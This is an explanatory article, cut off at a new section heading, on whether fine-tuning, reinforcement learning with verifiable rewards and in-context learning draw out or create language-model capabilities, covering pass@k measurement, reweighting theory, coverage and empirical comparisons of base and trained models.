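# How much new capability fine-tuning and in-context learning add to language models

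## What counts as a new capability, and how models are trained after pre-training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its developers train it in stages. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of data, so that it answers questions, writes working code or reasons through a problem. A user can also change what the model does without training it, by placing examples or information in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

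Researchers disagree about how much the steps after pre-training add. Some think a model gains nearly all its abilities in pre-training and that later training only brings them out. Others think fine-tuning can give a model new abilities. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a good deal of the disagreement arises because different papers use "new capability" to mean different things.

### What each stage of training does

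The weights of a model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into predictions. They start random. During pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and an optimisation algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold most of the model's knowledge and its general command of language. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes this process for an openly documented model with 375 billion weights. The team, based at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, much of it machine-written.

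Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. The K2 Team used another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data: long documents, worked reasoning, code, instructions with answers, and records of AI agents using tools. Developers used the term loosely before *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offered a working definition, and it still has no standard one. Mid-training also affects the results of later training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared a Nemotron model with and without 280 billion tokens of mid-training, after identical supervised fine-tuning. Mid-training raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, from 11.7 to 15.7.

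Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with responses that the developers want. The model learns to reproduce each response token by token, through the same kind of weight update as in pre-training. Usually only the response contributes to the training signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses 9.01 million examples containing 44.5 billion tokens, but masks the system messages, user turns and tool outputs, which leaves 27 billion tokens that contribute. Many developers follow SFT with preference tuning, which pairs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and pushes the model toward the better one.

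Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, trains a model on its own attempts at a problem instead of giving it answers to copy. A program checks each attempt, for example by testing whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests, and the weight update makes successful attempts more probable. This simple check replaces the learned model of human preferences that earlier methods used to score attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, all of them get the same score, and the update moves the weights little or not at all toward a correct solution. Much of the later argument depends on this consequence.

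The order of the stages varies. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR. The K2 Team trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, then applied SFT to close the remaining gaps. Pre-training used most of the computing in both projects. For the Olmo model with 32 billion weights, training through the end of the mid-training and long-context stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

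Comparisons of a model before and after post-training need to account for what it was trained on earlier. The usual starting point is a base model, which has not yet gone through post-training. But Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and written-out reasoning into Olmo's mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training, and the K2 Team put instruction-following data into pre-training. Such a base model has already been trained on much of what post-training rewards. If RLVR then brings out a skill quickly, the skill may come more from a few billion well-chosen tokens than from raw web text.

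### Learning in context and reasoning out of context

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, so its effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) prompted GPT-3 with worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. Performance with examples rose steeply with model size, though GPT-3 still struggled on some tasks. The fixed weights compute each next token from everything in the prompt, so a prompt of English sentences with their French translations makes a French translation the probable continuation.

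A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, works in the same way, because each written step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If the model writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won that year, and then answers Cela, this is in-context reasoning, because the linking year is in the text it has written. If the model answers Cela immediately, with no text in between, Evans calls it out-of-context reasoning, because the premises and the step that joins them come from training and appear neither in the prompt nor in any written reasoning.

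Evans assumes the joining happens in the forward pass, the computation that produces a token. He concedes that it is often impossible to tell whether a model reasoned or remembered the whole answer, so researchers look for questions, like this one, that nobody is likely to have written down. The ability, which other authors define somewhat differently, matters for fine-tuning because a fact a model can recite on request is much less useful than one it can combine with others without being prompted.

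### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The dispute over what post-training adds goes back largely to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The team fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of commercial systems, and rated them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. Adding 30 sample dialogues to the training set markedly improved the model's multi-turn conversation.

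This is good evidence that a strong base model needs very little data to learn to present its answers well. It is weaker evidence about capability, because answers to requests for recipes or parenting advice are judged more on tone and format than on reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) makes this objection and asks whether post-training might still improve reasoning or add knowledge from after the pre-training cutoff.

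Zhou and colleagues also left their main terms undefined. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) list "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" among these terms, and trace two kinds of confusion to them. Supporters offered different arguments (few examples suffice, few weights need to change, a good prompt is enough) without showing that these were about the same thing. Critics took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after very little training, and called it incomplete after showing that performance keeps rising on many tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a formal version based on program length.

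### Four things "new capability" can mean

The mildest claim is that the model has become more reliable. It used to solve a problem occasionally and now solves it nearly every time. This can matter a great deal. If a task takes twenty steps that succeed or fail independently, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 99% increases the success rate of the whole task from about 1% to 82%.

A stronger claim concerns reach: the model now solves problems that no feasible number of attempts solved before.

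Another test is transfer to tasks that training did not include. A model can solve all its training problems by memorising the answers, so testing transfer requires knowing what the model has already seen. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between one set of their reinforcement learning problems and the earlier training data. They warn that when mid-training data contain the test questions, training with spurious rewards can work as well as training with true ones.

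Finally, "new" can mean that the gain lasts, both after the session ends and after further training. A model given a manual for an unfamiliar programming language in its prompt may write programs it otherwise could not, but it loses this ability when the session ends. Fine-tuning stores the gain in the weights, so it outlasts the session, though later training may overwrite it.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call a gain in reliability "capability elicitation" and a gain in reach "capability creation". Elicitation raises the probability of behaviour that the model could already produce in practice, while creation makes behaviour practically reachable that was not before. Neither term is tied to a particular training method. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can teach behaviour that the student would rarely or never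 have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make rare successes common. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports what looks like plain elicitation. A small Qwen model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, but the original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

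### Counting attempts with pass@k

To tell elicitation from creation, one has to know how often the model succeeded before training. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

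1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample selections that contain nothing but failures. Say that a model gives ten answers, one of them correct, and k is 5. Of the 252 possible selections of five, 126 miss the correct answer, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed 10% success rate into the simpler formula would give 41%. That shortcut comes out too low on average, and Chen and colleagues advise against it. They then average the estimate over all the problems in a benchmark.

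Their own model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100 samples. Success rates varied widely between problems. Three that they print had rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. Even a problem that the model fails 199 times out of 200 has a 39% chance of being solved at least once in 100 attempts. GPT models of comparable size without the extra training on code stayed near zero even with 100 attempts, so by this measure fine-tuning had created the ability. But fine-tuning on this scale is hard to distinguish from pre-training, because it used 100 billion tokens, and Chen and colleagues found that starting from a pre-trained model made training converge faster but gave no better results than starting from scratch.

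The table applies the formula to three success rates.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 92% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.26% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 63% |

Suppose that reinforcement learning raises the success rates of both the one-in-a-hundred model and the one-in-a-million model to 90%. An evaluator who had drawn 256 samples from each before training would very probably have seen the one-in-a-hundred model succeed, and would call its gain elicitation. She would almost certainly have seen only failures from the one-in-a-million model, and would conclude that training had created the skill, even though the two models' original success rates differed only in degree, by a factor of 10,000.

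A larger k reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because repeated failures only put an upper limit on the success rate. At 95% confidence, 256 failures in a row are still compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%, and a million failures with a rate of three in a million. Qu (2026) makes the general point in *Primitives and Paths* that finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. Li and Liu add that language models give some probability to a great many strings of tokens. On a strict reading, then, a model "can" already produce many things that it will never produce, and hardly anything would count as creation. Both papers therefore define what a model can do relative to a feasible budget.

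Qu counts both a solution that turns up once in five attempts and one that turns up once in 100,000 as amplification, but a training run that samples a few dozen attempts per problem will almost never produce the rarer one and so has nothing to reinforce. Counting this way also makes the verdict depend on how the evaluator samples. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, rose from 0.2 for a single attempt to 0.8 for 100. An evaluator who keeps the temperature at 0.2 for 100 attempts will underestimate what the model can do.

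A large k can also overstate a model's ability. If the answer to a question is a whole number between 0 and 999, blind guessing has a pass@256 of about 23%. Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the base model's correct answers, so that lucky guesses are not mistaken for a skill the model already had.

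## What theory says about drawing out and creating capabilities

Reinforcement learning has far more successful attempts to learn from when a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts than when it solves it once in a billion. A simple mathematical model of training shows how much this starting rate matters.

### How far a reward can raise a rare answer

Suppose that training seeks the highest average reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability of it, and R(y) its reward. Training then maximises

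Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far q has moved from p, and β sets the price of moving. To find the best q, differentiate with respect to each q(y), using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

R(y) − β log[q(y) / p(y)] − β − λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, the solution is

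q(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1, the odds of success grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A success rate of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) rises to 99.6% (odds of about 222 to 1). A rate of one in a billion rises only to about one in 45,000, and a rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

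Reweighting alone can therefore produce large jumps on a benchmark. If a correct answer starts out a thousand times less probable than the most probable wrong answer, it ends up 22 times more probable than that wrong answer. Li and Liu, who derive the same formula, warn that such a jump is easy to mistake for a new capability.

The one-in-a-billion case looks hopeless only because of the chosen β. If β is halved to 0.05, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of 485 million, which raises the success rate from one in a billion to about 33%. With no penalty, as in some real training runs, the optimum puts all the probability on correct answers, however rare they were before training.

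The formula also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, has access to the reward of every possible answer, and can adjust each answer's probability separately. Real training stops after a finite number of noisy updates and uses rewards only for the answers the model samples. It also changes weights that all prompts share, so training on one problem can raise or lower the success rate on another.

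### What a limited number of attempts can find

Of these departures, sampling most limits the learning of rare answers, because the model learns almost nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With 16 attempts at a problem and a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. At a success rate of one in a million, about one group in 62,500 contains a success.

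Even a correct answer tells the model little. A pass/fail reward conveys the most information when the result is hardest to predict, at a success rate of 50%, and then it conveys one bit. At success rate p the maximum is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt, which is about 0.08 at 1%. The table sets these limits beside the optimum from the reweighting formula.

| Success rate before training | Success rate at the optimum (β = 0.1) | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Maximum information per attempt |
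|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 99.998% | 1 bit |
| 1% | 99.6% | 15% | 0.08 bit |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 0.016% | 0.0002 bit |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.0016% | 0.00002 bit |

At one in 100,000, the optimum is a respectable 18%, but 16 attempts will almost never get training started towards it.

Toby Ord published the information argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that pre-training provides about 3 bits per token for most of a run. A reasoning model may generate more than 10,000 tokens before it receives its single bit of information, and an agent on a long task may generate a million. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information for the same computation. He expects the resulting models to be narrower, with deep skill in the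 areas developers train on and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) used similar reasoning to predict that if reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a small number of trainable weights should be enough to store them. The company trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which could supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training an added set of 3 million weights worked as well as training the whole model. This fits the argument but doesn't show how many bits the model absorbed.

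The same document reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million attempts. If its success rate had stayed at one in a million on every problem, the run would have contained about five successes.

But success rates can change during training. In an essay on bits per sample, Dwarkesh Patel points out that trainers can keep the success rate in the useful range by making problems harder as the model improves, or by having the model play against an equally strong copy of itself. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a harder one from one in a million to one in a hundred, ordinary sampling can then find enough correct answers to learn from. Patel also thinks the information limit explains why RLVR so often seems to bring out only latent abilities, since training has almost nothing to learn from where the model almost never succeeds.

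Supervised fine-tuning avoids this limit because it shows the model the answer. By Patel's measure, an example the model would have produced once in a billion attempts carries about 30 bits. The difficulty is finding a person or system that can write such an example.

Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful they are. Ord acknowledges that a model may learn less than the information ceiling allows, that partial credit can raise the ceiling, and that much of what pre-training teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is nearly worthless. Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, extends this point to explain why reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten update steps, which pre-training never does. He speculates that most of the signal in next-token prediction concerns tokens that don't affect whether the task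 succeeds, while the single reward bit concerns only success. As support, he reports that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, despite a far denser signal. He accepts, though, that reinforcement learning can only move a model a short distance from where it starts, and that mid-training has to raise the success rate first.

A separate complaint is that reinforcement learning scales poorly. In *How Well Does RL Scale*, Ord estimates that it would need roughly a million times more compute to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, and he connects this to the method's low information yield. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the scaling data are thin and that efficiency has probably improved since the early reasoning models he relied on. It adds that reinforcement learning can also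 let models solve tasks that they could not have solved with any amount of inference compute.

### Coverage, and ways around it

The sampling argument turns on coverage, the probability that the base model gives to correct complete solutions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why pre-training, which only rewards predicting the next token, should produce good coverage at all. For a distribution π of target answers and a model p, they define

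Cov_N = the probability that an answer y drawn from π has π(y) / p(y) ≥ N

Coverage can be measured as the share of target answers whose probability under the model is too low by a factor of N or more, so a smaller value means better coverage. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. A small value is provably necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed.

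Developers usually judge pre-training by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model gives the actual text, but this average can be misleading. Suppose a model gives zero probability to one kind of answer that makes up 0.1% of the good ones. Its KL divergence from the good answers is infinite, yet it has lost only 0.1% of its coverage. The divergence also tends to grow with answer length. In a graph-reasoning experiment, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that it rose in proportion to length while coverage stayed the same. Coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the divergence kept falling, so the checkpoint that predicts text best may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

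The paper's main theorem is that next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy. The theorem assumes that some model of the chosen type could match the training data exactly. The paper also assumes that those data already contain good answers to the task. For reinforcement learning, it claims only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit of that kind. Let C be the largest factor by which the penalised optimum raises the probability of any answer. Up to a constant, any algorithm in their framework must draw at least

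min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

samples, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the second term is the familiar 22,000. The requirement stops there, even for a one-in-a-billion answer, because the penalised optimum never asks for a bigger increase.

The limit applies to computation. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can need few reward checks even when coverage is poor, which matters when each check is an expensive experiment or a human judgement. Under further assumptions, the computational limit is also weaker for an algorithm that explores from partly finished answers, because it needs good coverage of each next token instead of each whole answer. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete solution turns up about once in a million attempts. An algorithm that could recognise a good step and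 continue from it would need only about two tries per step.

Li and Liu explain elicitation and creation using free energy, which in physics is energy minus temperature times entropy. They treat negative reward as energy and β as temperature, and replace the entropy term with divergence from the base model. Minimising the result gives a formula that reweights the base model's outputs by reward. They then picture the model's behaviours as a landscape, where behaviours in "basins" appear under ordinary sampling and those in "tails" appear with enough samples. Raising the probability of either counts as elicitation. Behaviours behind "barriers" need a long run of improbable intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling doesn't reliably reach them. Reward alone won't get a model past a barrier, but search, rewards for good intermediate steps, or tools can, and Li and Liu count this as discovery. A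 final group of behaviours, which the base model cannot produce at all, requires new information or a different learning process.

This classification has no experiments behind it, and there is no agreed way to measure where a behaviour lies. It is useful for designing comparisons. When reinforcement learning beats ordinary supervised fine-tuning, it may be because a checker selected rare successes that the supervised data lacked. Li and Liu would therefore compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on answers that a checker has selected.

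### How much information a model still needs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' formal version of the superficial alignment hypothesis offers a partial explanation of how reinforcement learning can change a model so much if it delivers only kilobytes of information. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. They then allow the program to use a model's weights without counting them towards its length. Their hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available.

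Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built several kinds of programs and recorded the best score at each length. The shortest of these contained a compressed prompt, medium ones contained compressed examples for fine-tuning the model, and the longest contained added weights. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the pre-trained Olmo model with 32 billion weights scored 72.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Without such programs, the pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

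They also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. With randomly initialised weights, no program they tried got the 7-billion-weight Olmo model above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference. The smaller SmolLM3 model's score levelled off at 58.4% after pre-training, with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, and post-training raised its best score to 82.8%.

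Post-training made strong performance reachable with much shorter programs, and it took SmolLM3 to a level that none of the programs had reached from the pre-trained checkpoint. Part of the effect may come from exposure to the benchmark, since post-training for both models had included GSM8K's training data. Every measured length is only an upper limit, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found.

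The definition makes the target score explicit, which answers critics who had pointed to scores that keep rising with more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues agree that the last few points can require much more information. A program of about 151 kilobytes brought the larger Olmo model to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs barely improved on that. Other critics had retrained only a model's output layer, found that this did little for reasoning, and concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that retraining the output layer gives longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives, so its failure is weak evidence of how much information the task needs.

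The paper deliberately leaves open how short a program must be to count as superficial, so the hypothesis has no threshold to be tested against. It also measures only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A program of a few hundred bytes may be enough to give a base model a skill, but reinforcement learning may still never find it if the model's early attempts all fail.

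### When the prompt must beat the weights, and when it must lose

A developer with new material can put it in the prompt or fine-tune on it. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare the two by the bits each saves on held-out questions, where doubling the probability of the right answer saves one bit. They prove that, on average,

bits saved = information stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss

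Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, for example about the format of answers. Even examples with random labels can provide it. Decoding loss is the benefit lost when the model makes poor use of what it has stored.

The context window limits how much information a prompt can hold, and the capacity of the trained weights limits how much fine-tuning can store. In-context learning must therefore outperform fine-tuning if it saves more bits than the most fine-tuning could store plus the prior repair. Fine-tuning must outperform in-context learning if it saves more bits than the window's contents could provide about the question plus the prior repair. When all the material fits in the window and the model retains it, fine-tuning can outperform in-context learning by at most the in-context decoding loss.

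Chlon and Huang tested these rules on a transformer with 104,194 weights, using artificial regression problems for which they could calculate the information exactly. The rules were decisive in 25 of 64 comparisons and correct in all 25. With a window of 16 examples, learning in context stopped improving once the window was full, and fine-tuning did better from 256 examples on. When all the examples fitted in the window, learning in context beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per question.

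With GPT-2, by contrast, fine-tuning on Shakespeare passages beat putting them in the prompt by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, even though the passages fit in the context window. GPT-2 therefore failed to use at least that much of the information in its prompt. Nobody knows the exact information terms for natural text like this, so the rules for predicting which method will do better cannot be applied.

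The other limits are also hard to apply outside designed problems. Coverage, as Chen, Huang and colleagues define it, depends on the true distribution of good answers, which is generally unknown. Foster and colleagues prove their results for a simplified class of models, roughly equivalent to freezing everything except the last layer. The theory can establish that rewarding complete answers will almost never teach a solution with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, but not that a particular model's chance is that low or will stay that low once the model starts to improve on easier problems.

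## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model by sampling many answers before and after training and comparing pass@k. The trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get if training has taught it to solve new problems, but the base model should catch up as k grows if training has only made existing solutions more frequent.

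### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They paired each with a public version that other researchers had trained with RLVR on school and competition mathematics. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K to AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They drew 128 or 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the test set.

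With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a trained model that began nearly 30 points ahead ended up behind. The pattern was the same in coding and visual reasoning, although the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

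Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-level problems and tested it on those and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
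| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the problems outside the training set, the last 300 steps raised the score with one attempt by about three points but lowered the score with 256 attempts by more than four.

The fall on the training problems would not happen at the theoretical optimum, where the success rate on a problem can only rise, but real training doesn't reach that optimum. A solution that doesn't appear among the few sampled answers (eight per problem in this run) can become rarer while the model improves on something else. Accuracy counts for one of the public models are consistent with this explanation. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero.

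Not every run shows this loss, though. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of them finished with a pass@256 on the other problems between 69.2% and 69.7%, marginally above the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six finished slightly above the base model. These runs are more accurately described as level with the base model at large k than as worse. None of the algorithms changed pass@256 much, but all of them more than doubled pass@1.

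The models also solve mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In one block of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that every reasoning path the trained model uses already exists in the base model. Part of their evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. For each of two AIME problems, they took 16 answers from the trained model and found that these had low perplexity under the base model.

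This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, both because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over tokens, so a handful of improbable tokens barely change it. Suppose the base model gives five decisive tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 1% each. The answer's perplexity is only about 2% higher than if those tokens were certain, but its total probability is ten billion times lower. The answer would therefore have an ordinary perplexity but almost never appear in a sample.

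### Learning from a stronger model

Yue and colleagues found a different pattern with distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger model's solutions. They tested a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its much larger reasoning model, R1. The distilled model's curve was well above the base model's throughout, and they conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns that the student lacked.

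This fits the theory, which puts no sampling limit on supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) calls it "apples-to-oranges" because RLVR works with what the model already has, while distillation adds the teacher's resources. DeepSeek's 800,000 teacher responses probably contained new mathematical knowledge as well as a style of reasoning.

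To separate the effect of the teacher's style from that of new knowledge, the paper compares the base model and DeepSeek's distilled model with a third model, distilled only on questions that the base model could already answer correctly. If the teacher's style is enough to widen the range of questions a student can answer, the third model should improve too. If only DeepSeek's distilled model improves, the contrast that Yue and colleagues drew mainly reflects what the training data contain.

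### Whether the base model was guessing

A base model could also catch up at large k through lucky guesses, a particular risk on AIME with its 1,000 possible answers.

Yue and colleagues read solutions to check whether correct answers came from correct reasoning. For GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they looked for at least one correct chain of thought. The base model had one for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally answered without writing any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution for five of six (they set a seventh aside as ambiguous), and the trained model for four of six.

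These are small samples, and the judgements are not always easy. In one base-model solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the problem is to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model gets a negative number, identifies this as an error, tries again, reaches a false equation, and finally arrives at the right answer, 73. It also adds up one total as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel. A strict grader would fail this solution, even though the method is right and the answer is not a guess.

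The curves also crossed in the coding results, which are better evidence against luck because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a different measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if the chain of thought is also correct. They argue that RLVR promotes correct reasoning even though it rewards only final answers, and that their measure resolves the conflict between earlier findings.

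Scoring a model's reasoning only helps if its answer depends on that reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting off the reasoning after each token and measuring how much the answer's probability differed from its probability after the full reasoning. The average difference is close to zero when the reasoning has no effect on the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks, including puzzles. RLVR raised accuracy, but the average difference fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect on the answer, training the model to answer directly gave similar accuracy.

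On such tasks, a correct chain of thought is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. But the reasoning became more important on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, and fine-tuning on a few good solutions before RLVR largely prevented the problem.

### Longer training and a planned order of problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually let a model surpass its base model. In their own run, the model's results at large k got worse as training continued, but the run used only 2,000 problems. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps went through them about 29 times. By the end, the model's pass@1 was 42.5% on those problems and 28.3% on the others, so overfitting may have caused some of the lost coverage.

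In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about long runs. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite that work as showing that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model solves. In their own study, they change which problems the model trains on and in what order.

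Their starting point is a detail of GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these trained models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and weights each answer by

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of eight answers is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every weight is zero, so the hardest problems contribute nothing to training, even though new ability would have to show on those problems.

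In each round of the curriculum, the model first attempts every training problem 256 times, to find the ones it solves rarely or never. A stronger model then writes solutions to a few problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those solutions. They then run ordinary GRPO on problems within a selected range of difficulty. They ran three rounds on five models, using 20 to 43 of the stronger model's solutions in each round.

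Average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The largest gains were on AIME, where Qwen3-8B rose from 23.3% to 50.0% on the 2024 problems.

Every round includes solutions from a stronger model, so the method's results aren't evidence that reinforcement learning alone expands the set of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues compare the full method only with the starting model and with plain RLVR, so their results don't separate the teacher's effect from the effect of the ordering. Plain RLVR also beat the curriculum at pass@256 on two of the three tests of Qwen3-8B. It raised that model's score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, an exception to the pattern that Yue and colleagues reported.

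The starting scores are a further difficulty. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of Qwen3-8B 256 attempts at the AIME problems of 2022 to 2025, and it solved 68.3% of them. The studies used different prompts and settings, but the gap between their starting scores is wide enough to suggest that Cai and colleagues' test conditions lowered the untrained model's score. The model may therefore already have had some of the ability that training appeared to add. Cai and colleagues' figures also conflict in places. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on MATH500 after the curriculum is 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another.

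### Reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first

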